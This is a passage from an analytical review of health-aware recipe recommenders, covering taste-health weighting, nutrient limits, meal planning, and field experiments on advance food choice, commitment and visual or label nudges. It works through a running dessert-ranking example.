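Elsweiler, Harvey and colleagues (2015), in *Bringing the "healthy" into food recommenders*, had earlier proposed treating health as part of the recommendation problem. Their approach, as Trattner and Elsweiler's review of the field sets it out, scores each recipe *i* by a weighted sum:

score(*i*) = *λ* × *r*(*i*)/max *r* − (1 − *λ*) × *n*(*i*)/max *n*

Here *r*(*i*) is the rating the system predicts for a recipe, and *n*(*i*) is the nutritional error, the recipe's distance from an ideal set of nutrient values. Dividing each by its maximum over all recipes puts both on a similar scale. The weight *λ* ranges from 0, where only nutrition counts, to 1, where only taste counts. The review suggests starting at 0.5.

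Suppose Marta's app has three desserts to rank. A is the cheesecake, with a predicted rating of 4.8 and an FSA score of 11. B has a rating of 4.5 and a score of 7, and C has a rating of 3.9 and a score of 4. Write *w* for the health weight, 1 − *λ*, and measure health as (12 − FSA)/8, which runs from 0 to 1. (Subtracting an error of (FSA − 4)/8 would give the same ranking, since the two versions differ by the same amount for every recipe.)

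| Recipe | Rating ÷ 4.8 | (12 − FSA)/8 | Score at *w* = 0 | Score at *w* = 0.2 | Score at *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.125 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 0.563 |
| B | 0.938 | 0.625 | 0.938 | 0.875 | 0.781 |
| C | 0.813 | 1.000 | 0.813 | 0.850 | 0.906 |

A and B tie when the weighted loss in taste equals the weighted gain in health, (1 − *w*) × 0.0625 = *w* × 0.5, or *w* = 0.11. B and C tie when (1 − *w*) × 0.125 = *w* × 0.375, or *w* = 0.25. Marta therefore sees A, the cheesecake, first when *w* is below 0.11, B when it is between 0.11 and 0.25, and C when it is above 0.25. An even split (*w* = 0.5) puts C first, the dessert she would like least, even though it sounds like a neutral starting point.

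The thresholds also depend on the scaling, so a health weight of one half has no definite meaning until the scales for both ratings and health are fixed. If the designers stretch the ratings so that the best of the three desserts gets 1 and the worst gets 0, the winner changes at 0.40 and 0.64, and an even split puts B first.

Reported losses in accuracy vary just as widely. Trattner and Elsweiler tried linear combinations on the Allrecipes data and found accuracy close to that of random recommendations, though they do not give the weights they used. Starke, Trattner and colleagues (2021), in *The Cholesterol Factor*, found the reverse with 1,031 recipes and 50,681 ratings from the same site. They used Norwegian guidelines for people with high cholesterol to score each recipe from −5 to 5 on fat, saturated fat and sugar, with higher scores being healthier, and added a multiple of the total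 to the predicted rating.

| Weight | Precision of the top five | Average cholesterol score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970 | −0.16 |
| 0.02 | 0.970 | 1.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.969 | 4.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.821 | 4.96 |
| 2 | 0.555 | 4.91 |

A weight of 0.1 produced nearly all the improvement in health, with almost no loss of precision. Larger weights only reduced precision, probably because few healthier recipes were left in the collection. Starke and colleagues recommend a weight of about 0.1 when a designer knows nothing about a user's health preferences.

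The result is less reassuring than it looks. Precision here is the share of recommended recipes that the user gave at least 4 stars out of 5, so replacing a recipe someone loved with one they merely liked does not lower it. About 87 per cent of all ratings were that high, and a random ranking already reached a precision of 0.70 in the top-ten test. The weight of 0.1 is not small either, because the cholesterol score spans 30 points. It can move the healthiest recipe 3 stars relative to the least healthy one, on a rating scale with only 4 stars between its ends.

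### Limits instead of weights

A designer can avoid trading taste against health by setting a hard limit. In the example, a maximum FSA score of 7 would remove the cheesecake and put B first, however much Marta liked it. Yang, Hsieh and colleagues (2017) built a meal recommender, Yum-me, that works this way. Users first state any dietary restrictions, such as vegan or halal, and their aims for calories, protein and fat. The system drops the meals that do not fit. It then learns users' tastes from a quiz in which they compare pictures of food, and ranks the remaining meals by those tastes.

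Yum-me uses people's stated preferences to decide which meals are eligible and their quiz choices to rank those meals. In a study with 60 people, it raised the acceptance of recommended healthy meals by 42.63 per cent compared with a recommender that relied on a survey alone. This shows that learning someone's tastes helps once there are limits on which meals are eligible. It doesn't show how much those limits reduce enjoyment, because the study didn't compare Yum-me with a system that had no limits.

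A limit also removes a dessert just over Marta's fat allowance and keeps one just under it, although the difference may be smaller than the error in the nutrient estimates. Yang and colleagues leave it to nutritionists or coaches to turn a health goal into nutrient targets, so a user with a sensible goal but a badly chosen target would get the wrong meals, however well the list was ranked.

### Planning a whole day

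Applying the limits to a day's food instead of a single dish leaves more room for favourites. Marta could have her cheesecake if breakfast and lunch were lean enough. Elsweiler and Harvey (2015), in *Towards Automatic Meal Plan Recommendations for Balanced Nutrition*, tested the idea by pairing each of 64 real people's tastes with each of 100 invented profiles of height, weight, activity and weight goal. For each of the 6,400 pairs, they took the recipes the person would probably like best and searched every combination of a breakfast and two main meals for one that met the nutritional targets.

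The method produced a plan for 4,025 pairs, or 63 per cent. Its drawback was missing plans rather than lower-ranked favourites. People who needed many calories were hard to serve with three fixed portions, and so were people who liked a narrow range of ingredients. Six of the 64 taste profiles produced no plan.

Trattner and Elsweiler repeated the search on Allrecipes without accounting for personal tastes. They tried all 1.55 billion combinations of the site's labelled breakfasts, lunches and dinners, of which 141 million provided at least 1,600 kilocalories. Among those, 1,358 plans, or about one in 100,000, met all seven WHO ranges, although only four individual recipes did. A planner that also accounted for someone's tastes would have far fewer plans to choose from. The 309 recipes that also carried the site's "Healthy" label contained so little energy that only 108 combinations of them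 reached 1,600 kilocalories, and just one of those met all seven ranges.

The plans did much worse on the FSA score, with three quarters of them at 12, the worst possible value. This is probably because the traffic lights suit single products. A person who gets 30 per cent of 1,600 kilocalories from fat eats about 53 g of it, far above the 21 g at which one portion turns red. *MealRec+* (2024), a dataset for recommending meals of several courses, avoids this by averaging the scores of the courses. But an average gives a small side salad the same weight as a large lasagne, so adding the salad improves the meal's score even if the diner eats the same amount of lasagne.

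### Graph-based and language-model systems

More recent systems try to learn taste and health together. In *MOPI-HFRS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that weighted sums rest on subjective judgements about what matters. They used NHANES, an American health survey that combines medical data with records of what people ate, to build a network linking people to foods. Foods have tags such as "low sodium", and people have tags for what they need. A person gets the low-sodium tag if they are on a low-salt diet or have high blood pressure. The tag merges two things that can conflict, since someone with high blood pressure may not want to give up salt.

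The system has three objectives: predicting what people eat, matching their health tags and varying the nutrients. It recalculates how to combine them at each training step instead of using fixed weights, aiming for a Pareto-optimal result, in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. In tests on the seven macronutrient tags, adding this recalculation cut recall, the share of the foods people had eaten that appeared in a list of twenty, from 13.02 to 12.91 per cent. The share of recommended foods that matched at least one of the person's tags rose from 37.6 to 38.1 per cent, well within the variation between runs. The clear gain was in variety, with the system recommending 10.6 per cent of all foods at least once, up from 0.6 per cent.

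Designers who aim for Pareto optimality still have to make the judgement that Zhang and colleagues dislike. Marta's three desserts are all Pareto optimal, because switching from any one to another gives up either taste or health. The training procedure has to stop somewhere among such options, and where it stops depends on how the designers defined and scaled the objectives.

An overlapping team later compared eleven recommenders on a network built from the same survey, with food prices added. In that comparison, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GLEN-Bench*, accuracy and health did not pull steadily against each other:

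| System | Recall in top 20 | Foods matching a health tag |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, a basic graph network | 9.65% | 26.5% |
| NGCF, graph-based collaborative filtering | 12.93% | 34.0% |
| RecipeRec, a food recommender | 12.72% | 39.6% |
| MOPI-HFRS | 13.25% | 38.2% |

RecipeRec scored 0.2 points lower than NGCF on recall but almost 6 points higher on health, while MOPI-HFRS beat NGCF on both. The health measure is lenient, because a food counts as suitable if it shares one tag with the user. A sugary food low in salt would therefore count as suitable for someone who needs to cut both sugar and salt. About six in ten recommended foods still failed to qualify.

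*An LLM-RAG Approach for Healthy Eating Index-Informed Personalized Food Recommendations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an OpenAI model writes advice using only foods retrieved from a nutrition database. The system ranks the foods by *α* × (expected gain in the Healthy Eating Index) + *β* × (fit with the user's profile). The index measures from 0 to 100 how well a diet follows American guidelines. Across 2,416 survey respondents, the simulated diets gained 6.45 points on average, and the share scoring above 50 rose from 45 to 61 per cent.

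The simulation assumes that everyone adopts every suggestion. The system selects foods for their effect on the index, so some gain was almost certain. Wang and colleagues report no measure of whether the respondents would have liked or accepted the food, so the loss in accuracy is unknown. They name trials of real behaviour as the next step.

### No click log contains the weight

Each of these methods requires designers to decide how much liking to give up for health, whether they set *λ*, a multiplier, a limit or a pair of coefficients. They can't learn the right amount by tuning *w* to predict Marta's clicks as well as possible, because her predicted ratings already include any influence health has on her clicking. If she tends to avoid fatty desserts, those desserts have lower predicted ratings. Adding a health term can correct faults in the predictor, such as the tilt towards popular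 recipes on Allrecipes, but with a perfect predictor the best-fitting weight is zero and the cheesecake stays ranked first.

A hundred clicks on A over B would show how Marta chooses, but not whether she wants health to count for more than it does in her choices, which is what *w* should represent. In practice, the people building the system have set the number. The review describes setting *λ* according to the priorities of the researcher or practitioner. Starke and colleagues chose the point where the health gains levelled off, which depends on the recipes in the collection, not on what users wanted.

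Marta could supply the weight herself. A slider from 0 to 1 would mean little to her, but the app could show her the three desserts on Sunday and ask which one she would like it to suggest on Wednesday. If she picks B, her weight lies between 0.11 and 0.25 on the scaling above, and a few more sets of three would narrow the range. The weight would then come from her own answer, though that answer would be an advance choice, and it is doubtful whether advance choices deserve more trust.

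### Past choices as the answer key

The accuracy figures have a related weakness, because an offline test treats past choices as the correct answers. If Marta's hidden rating is for the cheesecake and the system recommends B, the test records a miss, even if she would have enjoyed B. It also records a miss for any recipe she never came across. A system that helped her change her diet as she wished would score badly, because it would recommend recipes unlike those she chose before. The 19 per cent that LDA lost to re-ranking therefore combines recipes people would have disliked with recipes they had never seen and changes they might have welcomed. The loss could also understate the harm, since no offline test can detect users who leave because the food looks dull.

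There is a reasonable case for treating such records as evidence of what people eat. West, White and Horvitz (2013), in *From Cookies to Cooks*, surveyed people about the last online recipe they had cooked from and concluded that recipe look-ups are a good approximation of the dietary preferences of people who use online recipes. That supports reading clicks as revealed choice but leaves open whether people would like to choose differently. Answering that requires studies with people, such as the test of healthier substitutes by Elsweiler, Trattner and Harvey (2017) in *Exploiting food choice biases for healthier recipe recommendation*.

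The health figures don't show whether the recommendations served users' goals, because Allrecipes users never told the researchers what they were trying to eat. Trattner and Elsweiler cite an earlier study that found one group of users who preferred healthy recipes and a larger group who did not care about health. For the larger group, a healthier list may be a worse one. Marta does have a health goal, but a better FSA score matches it only loosely. She asked for less saturated fat, and re-ranking the LDA lists reduced it from 3.7 to 2.4 g per 100 g, but both levels are rated amber. Sugar, which she had not mentioned, fell by more than half.

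## Field experiments on choosing food in advance and on the spot

Marta could set how much weight her app gives to health by choosing on Sunday what it should suggest on Wednesday. This is worth doing only if her Sunday and Wednesday choices would differ. We can't tell whether they would from a click log, because the options on the screen change from day to day. Several economists and psychologists have therefore offered people the same foods twice, first well in advance and then on the spot.

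### A surprise at the door

*Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020) reports an experiment with 389 customers of two grocery stores in low-income areas of Chicago and Los Angeles. The customers signed up for free home delivery without knowing it was part of a study. Each chose $10 worth of food from a list of 20 items priced at $1 each, half fruits and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. A week later, the delivery person brought the basket, showed the customer some extra items and offered up to four exchanges. In Los Angeles the extras were all 20 foods, and in Chicago they were four that the customer had rated highly. Customers could have ordered their final basket in the first place, so every exchange counts as dynamic inconsistency.

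About 38 per cent of customers exchanged something at the first delivery. Half of the Los Angeles group then got a second surprise offer, which brought the share who ever exchanged anything to 46 per cent. The balance between produce and snacks changed in 112 baskets, and in 96 of them the customer gave up produce.

The effect on diet was small. Across all 474 baskets, customers averaged 0.19 fewer fruits and vegetables out of ten items and 59 more kilocalories, an increase of about 2 per cent. Across the 203 baskets with an exchange, they averaged about 0.45 fewer fruits and vegetables and 139 more kilocalories. In 91 of those 203, the customer kept the same balance, perhaps by swapping one fruit for another. Such a swap is also inconsistent but has little to do with temptation. In about one basket in five, customers followed Marta's pattern of choosing produce in advance and snacks at the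 door.

### Hunger and the pull of the present

A customer may simply be hungrier at the door than in the store. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) separated the effect of hunger from that of delay. Infante and colleagues later cited their snack experiment against advance choice. Read and van Leeuwen offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack for the following week. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the others were chocolate bars, crisps and a salty nut snack. Employees chose either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, and their snacks were delivered at one of those two times, making four groups of 50. At delivery, the researchers let everyone choose again and claimed not to know what anyone had ordered.

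| When ordering | At delivery | Ordered fruit | Fruit orderers who switched | Took fruit (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% | 8% |
| Full | Hungry | 44% | 82% | 12% |
| Hungry | Full | 56% | 69% | 18% |
| Full | Full | 74% | 62% | 30% |

Hunger clearly affected what people ordered. Of those ordering a snack to eat after lunch, 74 per cent chose fruit if they were full when they ordered, against 56 per cent if they were hungry. But hunger cannot explain why people later switched, because the share choosing fruit fell from 74 to about 30 per cent even in the group that was full both when ordering and when making the final choice. Hardly anyone switched towards fruit. The researchers reminded people who felt bound by their order that they could have any snack they wanted. This may have encouraged switching, but it gave people no reason to switch towards chocolate.

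Read and van Leeuwen explain the pattern with a model in which people count today's benefits in full and multiply all later benefits by a factor *β*, which is below 1. In their example, a healthy snack is worth 25 on the day and 200 afterwards, while an unhealthy one is worth 100 on the day and 100 afterwards. With *β* = 0.5, the values are:

| | Healthy snack | Unhealthy snack |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |
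| On the spot | 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 | 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 |

The person orders fruit and then takes chocolate, and with these values the same happens for any *β* below 0.75. This can happen even if the person predicts the future correctly. That fits the group that was hungry both times, who could tell how hungry they would be yet ordered more fruit than they took. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. In this model, a low *β* could be either a mistake or a measure of how much the person cares about today.

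The effect was smaller for lunch orders. In *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating*, VanEpps, Downs and Loewenstein (2016) first analyzed 1,389 online orders by employees of Humana, an American health-care company. Each extra hour between ordering and pick-up was associated with 31 to 38 fewer kilocalories, but the employees chose when to order. The researchers then had 296 employees order before 10 a.m. in some weeks and after 11 a.m. in others. Morning orders averaged 568 kilocalories and later ones 598, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.086). Even the later orders took half an hour to prepare, so nobody was choosing food to eat immediately.

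In the third study, 195 students ordered a free lunch either before a class or right after it, just before they received the food. Those who ordered before class chose 890 kilocalories on average, compared with 999 for those who ordered after. Students were hungrier after class, but hunger accounted for only about 25 kilocalories of the roughly 100-kilocalorie difference, and that estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

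### News, variety and appearances

People may also choose differently at delivery because they have learned something since ordering, such as that the lettuce looks limp. In Chicago all the produce was perishable and none of the snacks were, so Sadoff and colleagues used mostly perishable foods of both kinds in Los Angeles. The results were similar, and customers still valued produce less at delivery than when ordering after the analysis adjusted for perishability. The researchers also checked whether customers had become hungrier, had less food or had more children with them than when they ordered, and none of these changes predicted exchanges. Other ordinary surprises, such as a fuller fridge than expected, should push some people towards produce and others away from it. It remains possible that an unmeasured change affected most people in the same way.

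A wish for variety is harder to rule out as an explanation in the grocery experiment. Read and van Leeuwen mention earlier work in which people predicted they would want more variety in their snacks than they later did. The median grocery basket held ten different foods. Customers who ordered a variety to avoid boredom might later exchange the food they liked least. If that was often a vegetable, the exchanges would lean towards snacks without any lapse of self-control. The Amsterdam employees chose only one snack, so a wish for variety cannot explain why they switched.

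People may also order fruit to impress others. In both experiments, someone from the research team recorded the advance and on-the-spot choices, so a constant wish to impress would have affected them equally. But promising to eat an apple next week earns approval without requiring anyone to give up chocolate today. None of these experiments varied who was watching.

Online shoppers have no audience, and their orders change much less with delay. *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2010) used more than a million orders from 2005 to compare orders by the same customers of a North American online grocer. For orders placed two to five days before delivery, each extra day raised the share of spending on fresh foods by 0.24 percentage points, or 37 cents on an average order of $155, and lowered the share spent on treats by 0.04 points.

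Next-day orders, which were the majority, did not fit the pattern. They were about as healthy as orders placed two days ahead. In a follow-up survey, people who imagined ordering for the next day listed more food for specific meals, and they tended to describe that food as food they should eat. Planning a meal may therefore have some of the same effect as delay. The comparison is also observational, and customers who order early may have more food at home. The small effect might be due to the lack of an audience or, equally, to the lack of any same-day orders.

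### Patience with money

If people exchange food because they favor the present, they should also favor it in choices unrelated to food. Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2023), in *Time Preferences and Food Choice*, asked 807 low-income American shoppers when they would cash in an asset that started at $50 and grew to $63 if they waited. The earliest they could cash it in was a week later in one question and the same day in the other. Shoppers counted as present-focused if they waited less when they could have the money the same day.

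A one standard deviation increase in this measure of present focus was associated with spending 50 cents less on fruit and vegetables per trip, about 10 per cent of the average, and with 0.23 fewer servings a day. Present-focused shoppers also ate less produce relative to what they bought, which is consistent with planning well in the store and lapsing at home.

However, only about 9 per cent of the shoppers were present-focused. About 16 per cent showed the opposite pattern, and the rest gave matching answers to both questions. In the grocery experiment, 46 per cent exchanged food. Either questions about money fail to capture much of how strongly food tempts people, or many of the exchanges had other causes. Among the earlier studies that Brownback and colleagues review, one found only a modest correlation between present bias over money and over food, and another found that self-assessed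 patience did not predict snack choice.

### Who accepts commitment

Before a later delivery, Sadoff and colleagues asked customers whether they wanted to keep the option of exchanging food or commit to their order, and 53 per cent committed at least once. The share was 44 per cent among customers who had exchanged food earlier and 60 per cent among those who had not. In Chicago, 22 per cent of those who had exchanged something at the first delivery committed, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. In Los Angeles, 59 per cent did, compared with 91 per cent.

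Sadoff and colleagues suggest that the people with the largest self-control problems are the least aware of them. The lunch study offers some support, since 87 per cent of the employees who answered the question thought they ordered the same way in the morning as at lunchtime. But the average difference was only 30 kilocalories, so many of them may have been right.

A simpler reading is that someone who did not want to exchange anything last time gives up little by declining the option to exchange, whereas someone who swapped carrots for cake and enjoyed it has a reason to keep that option. The grocery experiment cannot distinguish between these readings, because Sadoff and colleagues did not ask customers to predict their own behaviour. They worried that rewarding accurate predictions would itself work as a commitment. Past behaviour also did not reliably predict later behaviour. Of 51 Los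 Angeles customers who exchanged nothing the first time and got a second surprise offer, 29 then exchanged something.

When and how the researchers asked may have mattered too. In Chicago, they phoned a few days before delivery to ask whether the customer would like extra items brought along, and 34 per cent said no. In Los Angeles, they asked right after the customer had placed the order, described the choice as keeping the option or sticking to the order, and added that either was no trouble. In that experiment, 78 per cent chose to stick to the order at least once. The customers and stores also differed, so the question may not explain the whole gap.

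In studies of saving and work, inconsistent people were slightly more likely to commit, the opposite of what Sadoff and colleagues found. A gym experiment they cite is closer to their result, because people who already exercised regularly were keener to commit.

Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Healthier by Precommitment*, tested a commitment with a financial penalty among households that already received 25 per cent off healthy groceries through a South African incentive programme. Households could pledge to raise the share of healthy food in their purchases by 5 percentage points for six months, losing the discount in any month they fell short. Thirty-six per cent agreed, and their share of healthy food rose by an average of 3.5 points. This was far more than the change in the grocery baskets but below the target, so some households must have forfeited discounts. The participants had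 volunteered, and the offer might do less for those who refused it. According to Tulane University's *Laying money on the line leads to healthier food choices*, shoppers were most likely to keep their promise when they risked losing the discount.

### Three measures of the same exchange

Whether commitment helps people depends on which of their choices should count. Sadoff and colleagues calculated the effects in three ways. Suppose a shopper can pick two foods from an apple, carrots, crisps and cake. She orders the apple and the carrots, then swaps the carrots for cake at the door. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks the apple above the crisps, but it does not rank carrots against cake because her two choices conflict.

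To rank them, Sadoff and colleagues assume that a food's value is a weighted sum of its attributes: whether it is a fruit or vegetable, and how much fat, carbohydrate and protein it contains. They estimate three sets of weights for each order:

- The advance weights come from what the shopper ordered and left out.
- The immediate weights come from what was in and out of the basket after any exchange.
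- The unambiguous weights come only from foods she treated the same way both times.

In the example, she kept the apple and passed over the crisps twice. The unambiguous weights would therefore favour produce, and replacing carrots with cake would count as a loss.

In the median basket with an exchange, exchanging lowered the basket's value to the customer by about 4 per cent under the advance weights and raised it by between 5 and 6 per cent under the immediate weights. A second method measured the effect in food. Under advance preferences, being free to exchange was equivalent to losing a fifth of one item out of ten, and under immediate preferences, being held to the order was an equal loss. The unambiguous weights did not settle which was better, since under them the exchange was a loss in 102 of the 203 baskets and in exactly half of the 68 cases where the other two measures disagreed.

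The next table shows how many of the 474 baskets each policy would leave better or worse for the customer.

| Policy | Baskets affected | Advance measure | Immediate measure | Unambiguous measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer commitment | 87 | 59 better, 28 worse | 34 better, 53 worse | 46 better, 41 worse |
| Require advance choice from everyone | 203 | 136 better, 67 worse | 70 better, 133 worse | 102 better, 101 worse |
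| Require it only where the unambiguous measure shows a loss from exchanging | 102 | 101 better, 1 worse | 69 better, 33 worse | 102 better, 0 worse |

Offering people the chance to commit to their order has little effect on any measure, because most who accept would not have exchanged anything. Sadoff and colleagues predict that the offer would cut the number of sweets by about 2 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if everyone had to stick to their order. In one week in Los Angeles, they offered commitment to a random half of the customers, whose baskets contained 9 per cent fewer calories. That suggests a larger effect, but the estimate is imprecise, and the effect on fruit and vegetables was not distinguishable from zero.

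The tailored rule in the last row looks best, and Sadoff and colleagues recommend studying it further. But its perfect score on the unambiguous measure is automatic, because the same measure is used to select the baskets. A grocer would have to predict next week's losses from this week's order. The weighted sum also doesn't account for a taste for variety, so a person who likes one slice of cake with nine items of produce could look like someone who chose the cake by mistake.

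The tailored rule would also override many refusals. By the unambiguous measure, commitment would have helped in 46 of the 102 baskets when Sadoff and colleagues offered it. The other 56 came from customers who never accepted commitment, but the rule would impose it on them.

### From an advance choice to a reflective goal

A reflective goal requires informed and unhurried thought, and these experiments required little of it. The grocery customers filled in an order sheet at a table in the store, and the Amsterdam employees told a stranger which snack they wanted. They made their advance choices longer before getting the food, but those choices were not necessarily more considered than their immediate ones.

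The Los Angeles customers also rated how much they liked eating each food and how often they felt they should eat it. Fruits and vegetables carried 43 per cent less weight in the liking ratings than in the "should" ratings. Advance choices therefore moved toward what people felt they should eat, which could reflect a personal aim or a doctor's advice that they repeat without adopting it.

Satisfaction after the meal is more direct evidence. In the student lunch experiment, those who ordered before class were about as satisfied as those who ordered afterwards, and they left a similar share of their food uneaten. They were also less likely to plan a snack before dinner (44 per cent, compared with 65 per cent). The lighter lunch seems to have left them little worse off. But each student ordered only once, so none of them could say which way of ordering they preferred.

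The best evidence of endorsement comes from customers who had exchanged food at the door and then chose to give up the option, because they knew from experience what it was like. The researchers asked some Los Angeles customers twice, and 61 of the 69 who committed the first time did so again. This suggests a settled view, although many of them had never exchanged anything. The 56 per cent who had exchanged food and never committed also knew what the option was like. Some of them may have misjudged themselves, but these experiments do not show that their orders reflected what they wanted better than their exchanges did.

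## Experiments with health nudges in recipe recommenders

The grocery customers and Amsterdam employees chose differently when they chose at a different time. Recipe sites can instead change what people see, such as the photograph, the order of the list, a label or a sentence of advice. If such changes lead people to choose different recipes, their clicks reflect the display as well as their tastes.

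### Two versions of the same dish

In their 2017 study of healthier substitutes, Elsweiler and colleagues considered a cook who has already decided on a dish, such as onion soup, and only has to pick a recipe. They first checked whether Allrecipes had enough similar recipes to make substitution possible. On average, each recipe had 116 others with very similar ingredients, and the median pair differed by one point on the FSA health score. Within these pairs, ratings were almost unrelated to healthiness (a correlation of 0.03). A site could therefore suggest a healthier onion soup without having to choose a lower-rated one.

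Information science students, 107 in the first study and 111 in the second, then each saw ten pairs of recipes. In every pair, one recipe had at least twice as much fat as the other. The first group saw titles and photographs, and the second also saw ingredients. The students said which recipe appealed to them more, which they thought had more fat, and which piece of information had decided their answer about fat.

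| Deciding information | Correct, title and photo only | Correct, ingredients shown too |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| Title | 53.2% | 53.0% |
| Ingredient list | – | 62.5% |
| All answers | 51.1% | 56.7% |

Without seeing the ingredients, the students did no better than chance. Photographs misled some of them. One photograph showed a high-fat dish with vegetables, and another showed the lower-fat dish paired with it beside cheesy pasta, though neither side was in its recipe. Even when one of two banana breads had "Lower Fat" in its title, almost a third of the answers were wrong. Students who cared more than average about healthy food were not reliably better at the task.

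The students could not tell which recipe had more fat, yet on average they preferred the fattier one. Elsweiler and colleagues give no percentage, so we don't know how strong this preference was. A click on the fattier recipe can rarely have been a considered choice of fat. The students were responding to something that tends to accompany fat. A model that used only properties of the photographs, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, predicted the preferred recipe about 65 per cent of the time.

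The students may still have had a taste for fat. A person can recognise a rich, creamy dish by its look, and enjoy it, without being able to tell which of two recipes has more fat. In that case the click is fair evidence of what the person would like to eat, but poor evidence that they weighed fat against health and chose fat. A designer who sees Marta click on cheesecake and concludes that she no longer minds about saturated fat is assuming that she made that choice.

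In the third study, 138 people from a wider range of backgrounds chose between recipes in pairs that the researchers had picked with the help of such models. The two recipes in each pair differed greatly in fat, and the model predicted that people would prefer the lower-fat one. Participants chose it 62.2 per cent of the time overall, 65.2 per cent for pairs picked on photographs alone and 59.3 per cent for pairs picked on a mixture of features. The median difference was about 8 g of fat per 100 g, which for an average portion is 16 per cent of the recommended daily limit.

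The researchers altered no photographs and had no control group, so the experiment tested whether they could predict choices better than chance. A recommender can find leaner substitutes that most people will pick over the original. The study does not show how many fatty recipes have such a substitute, or how a cook who had set out to make the fatty one would react. Someone who clicks on a soup because of its photograph has not made a considered choice about fat, even if that soup is the leaner one. Elsweiler and colleagues caution that people may not have been happy with their choices.

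### Better photographs and a healthier order

Starke and colleagues altered photographs in their 2021 experiment on recipe search. They asked 239 people to search for a burger, a salad, a pasta and a curry, and to choose the recipe they liked most from eight results each time. Half the results were healthy by FSA score. Everyone saw four versions of the page: one with the original photographs and the highest-rated recipes first, one with changed photographs, one with the healthiest recipes first, and one with both changes.

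| | Highest-rated first | Healthiest first |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos | about 8.1 | 7.64 |
| Changed photos | 7.61 | 7.32 |

The figures are average FSA scores of the chosen recipes. Each change alone improved the score by a little under half a point, which is equivalent to turning one nutrient from red to amber in nearly half of all choices. Together they improved it by about three quarters of a point. The 32 recipes in the experiment averaged 7.34, so people chose less healthy recipes than average without the changes and about average ones with both.

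After each choice, people rated the list and their chosen recipe. Satisfaction was the same on all four pages, and an equivalence test supported the conclusion that the changes had no meaningful effect on it. Satisfaction was also unrelated to the FSA score of the chosen recipe. These results are encouraging for designers who fear that healthier lists drive users away. But people rated recipes they had not cooked, so they were reporting how much they expected to enjoy them, and an attractive photograph may raise that expectation as well as the number of clicks.

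The ethical objection to visual nudges is strongest when applied to the method used here. The researchers used Photoshop to make all 16 photographs of unhealthy dishes less attractive, for example by dimming them or turning them yellow. They replaced ten of the 16 photographs of healthy dishes with stock pictures, chosen to resemble the original and to show most of the ingredients. A user of such a site would think she was comparing dishes, when the differences she saw were partly the result of photo editing. She could not correct for an influence she did not know about, and nobody had asked whether she wanted to eat more healthily.

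Defenders of nudges can reply that no page is neutral, because a list must have some order. A site that puts popular recipes first already favours less healthy food. Photographs can also mislead without researchers' intervention, as the one of chicken with the borrowed pasta did. Starke and colleagues cite earlier evidence that nudges can still work when people know about them, so a site could disclose its nudges.

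That reply is convincing for the order of a list. A heading such as "healthiest first" would explain the rule, and anyone who disliked it could sort the list another way. The reply also covers choosing the best of several genuine photographs of a dish, which Allrecipes often has. It does not justify making a burger look worse than it is. Some photographs mislead by accident, but that is a reason to correct them, and a site probably wouldn't tell users that it had made its burgers look less appealing. The technique can also be used for any purpose, and Starke and colleagues ask whether web shops should use it to promote their most profitable products. If Marta had asked the app to make leaner desserts more tempting, much of the objection would no longer apply, at least to the flattering photographs.

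### Labels, explained and unexplained

Nutrition labels influence people openly, and they provide the information the students lacked when they guessed fat content from a photograph. El Majjodi, Starke and Trattner (2022), in *Nudging Towards Health?*, gave 600 people either personalised or unpersonalised recipes, with traffic-light labels, Nutri-Score labels (which grade food from A to E) or no labels. People made healthier choices when the recipes were not personalised, which fits the offline finding that algorithms trained on ratings recommend less healthy recipes than a random draw. The labels made choosing easier when the recipes were personalised.

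*Boosting Health?* (Starke, El Majjodi and Trattner, 2022) tested traffic-light labels together with an explanation of what they mean. In the study, 244 people in Britain each received ten personalised recipes, five of them relatively healthy. About half first read a page explaining the labels and then saw them on the recipes, while the rest saw neither. The labelled group chose recipes with an average FSA score of 7.98, against 8.65 for the others, and the two groups were about equally satisfied.

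The researchers call this a boost, but the page also told people to cut down on foods with red lights, so it gave advice as well as instruction. Everyone who saw the labels also saw the explanation, so the study cannot separate the effect of seeing the colours from the effect of learning from the explanation.

*The Interplay between Food Knowledge, Nudges, and Preference Elicitation Methods* (El Majjodi, Starke and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment that tested labels alone, analysing the choices of 306 people. The average FSA score was 7.17 with traffic lights, 7.70 with a full table of nutrition facts and 7.64 with no label. The differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the researchers concluded that labels help more when someone explains them. That may be right, but the two experiments used different recipes and participants, so comparing them cannot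 show that the explanation is why the gap between traffic lights and no label was larger in the British study (0.67 points) than in this one (0.47).

Traffic-light labels also made people less satisfied with their chosen recipe, mainly those who thought they knew little about healthy eating. The full nutrition table, which is harder to read, had no such effect. The colours may have confused these users, or spoiled their pleasure in a recipe that had red labels. In the second case, lower satisfaction doesn't mean the choice was worse. Marta may be less pleased with a cheesecake after seeing its saturated fat marked in red, and still be glad that the app showed her.

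Labels have an advantage here over re-ranking by FSA score because they give each nutrient its own light, which lets Marta look at saturated fat and ignore the rest.

### Asking about goals at the start

The same experiment compared two ways of learning what people want. One version of the recommender asked users to pick a favourite from ten random recipes and then found others with similar ingredients. The other asked about their weight, whether they wanted to change it, and their exercise, sleep, mood, cooking experience and available time. People who used the second version chose healthier recipes, with an average FSA score of 7.14, compared with 7.85 for the first.

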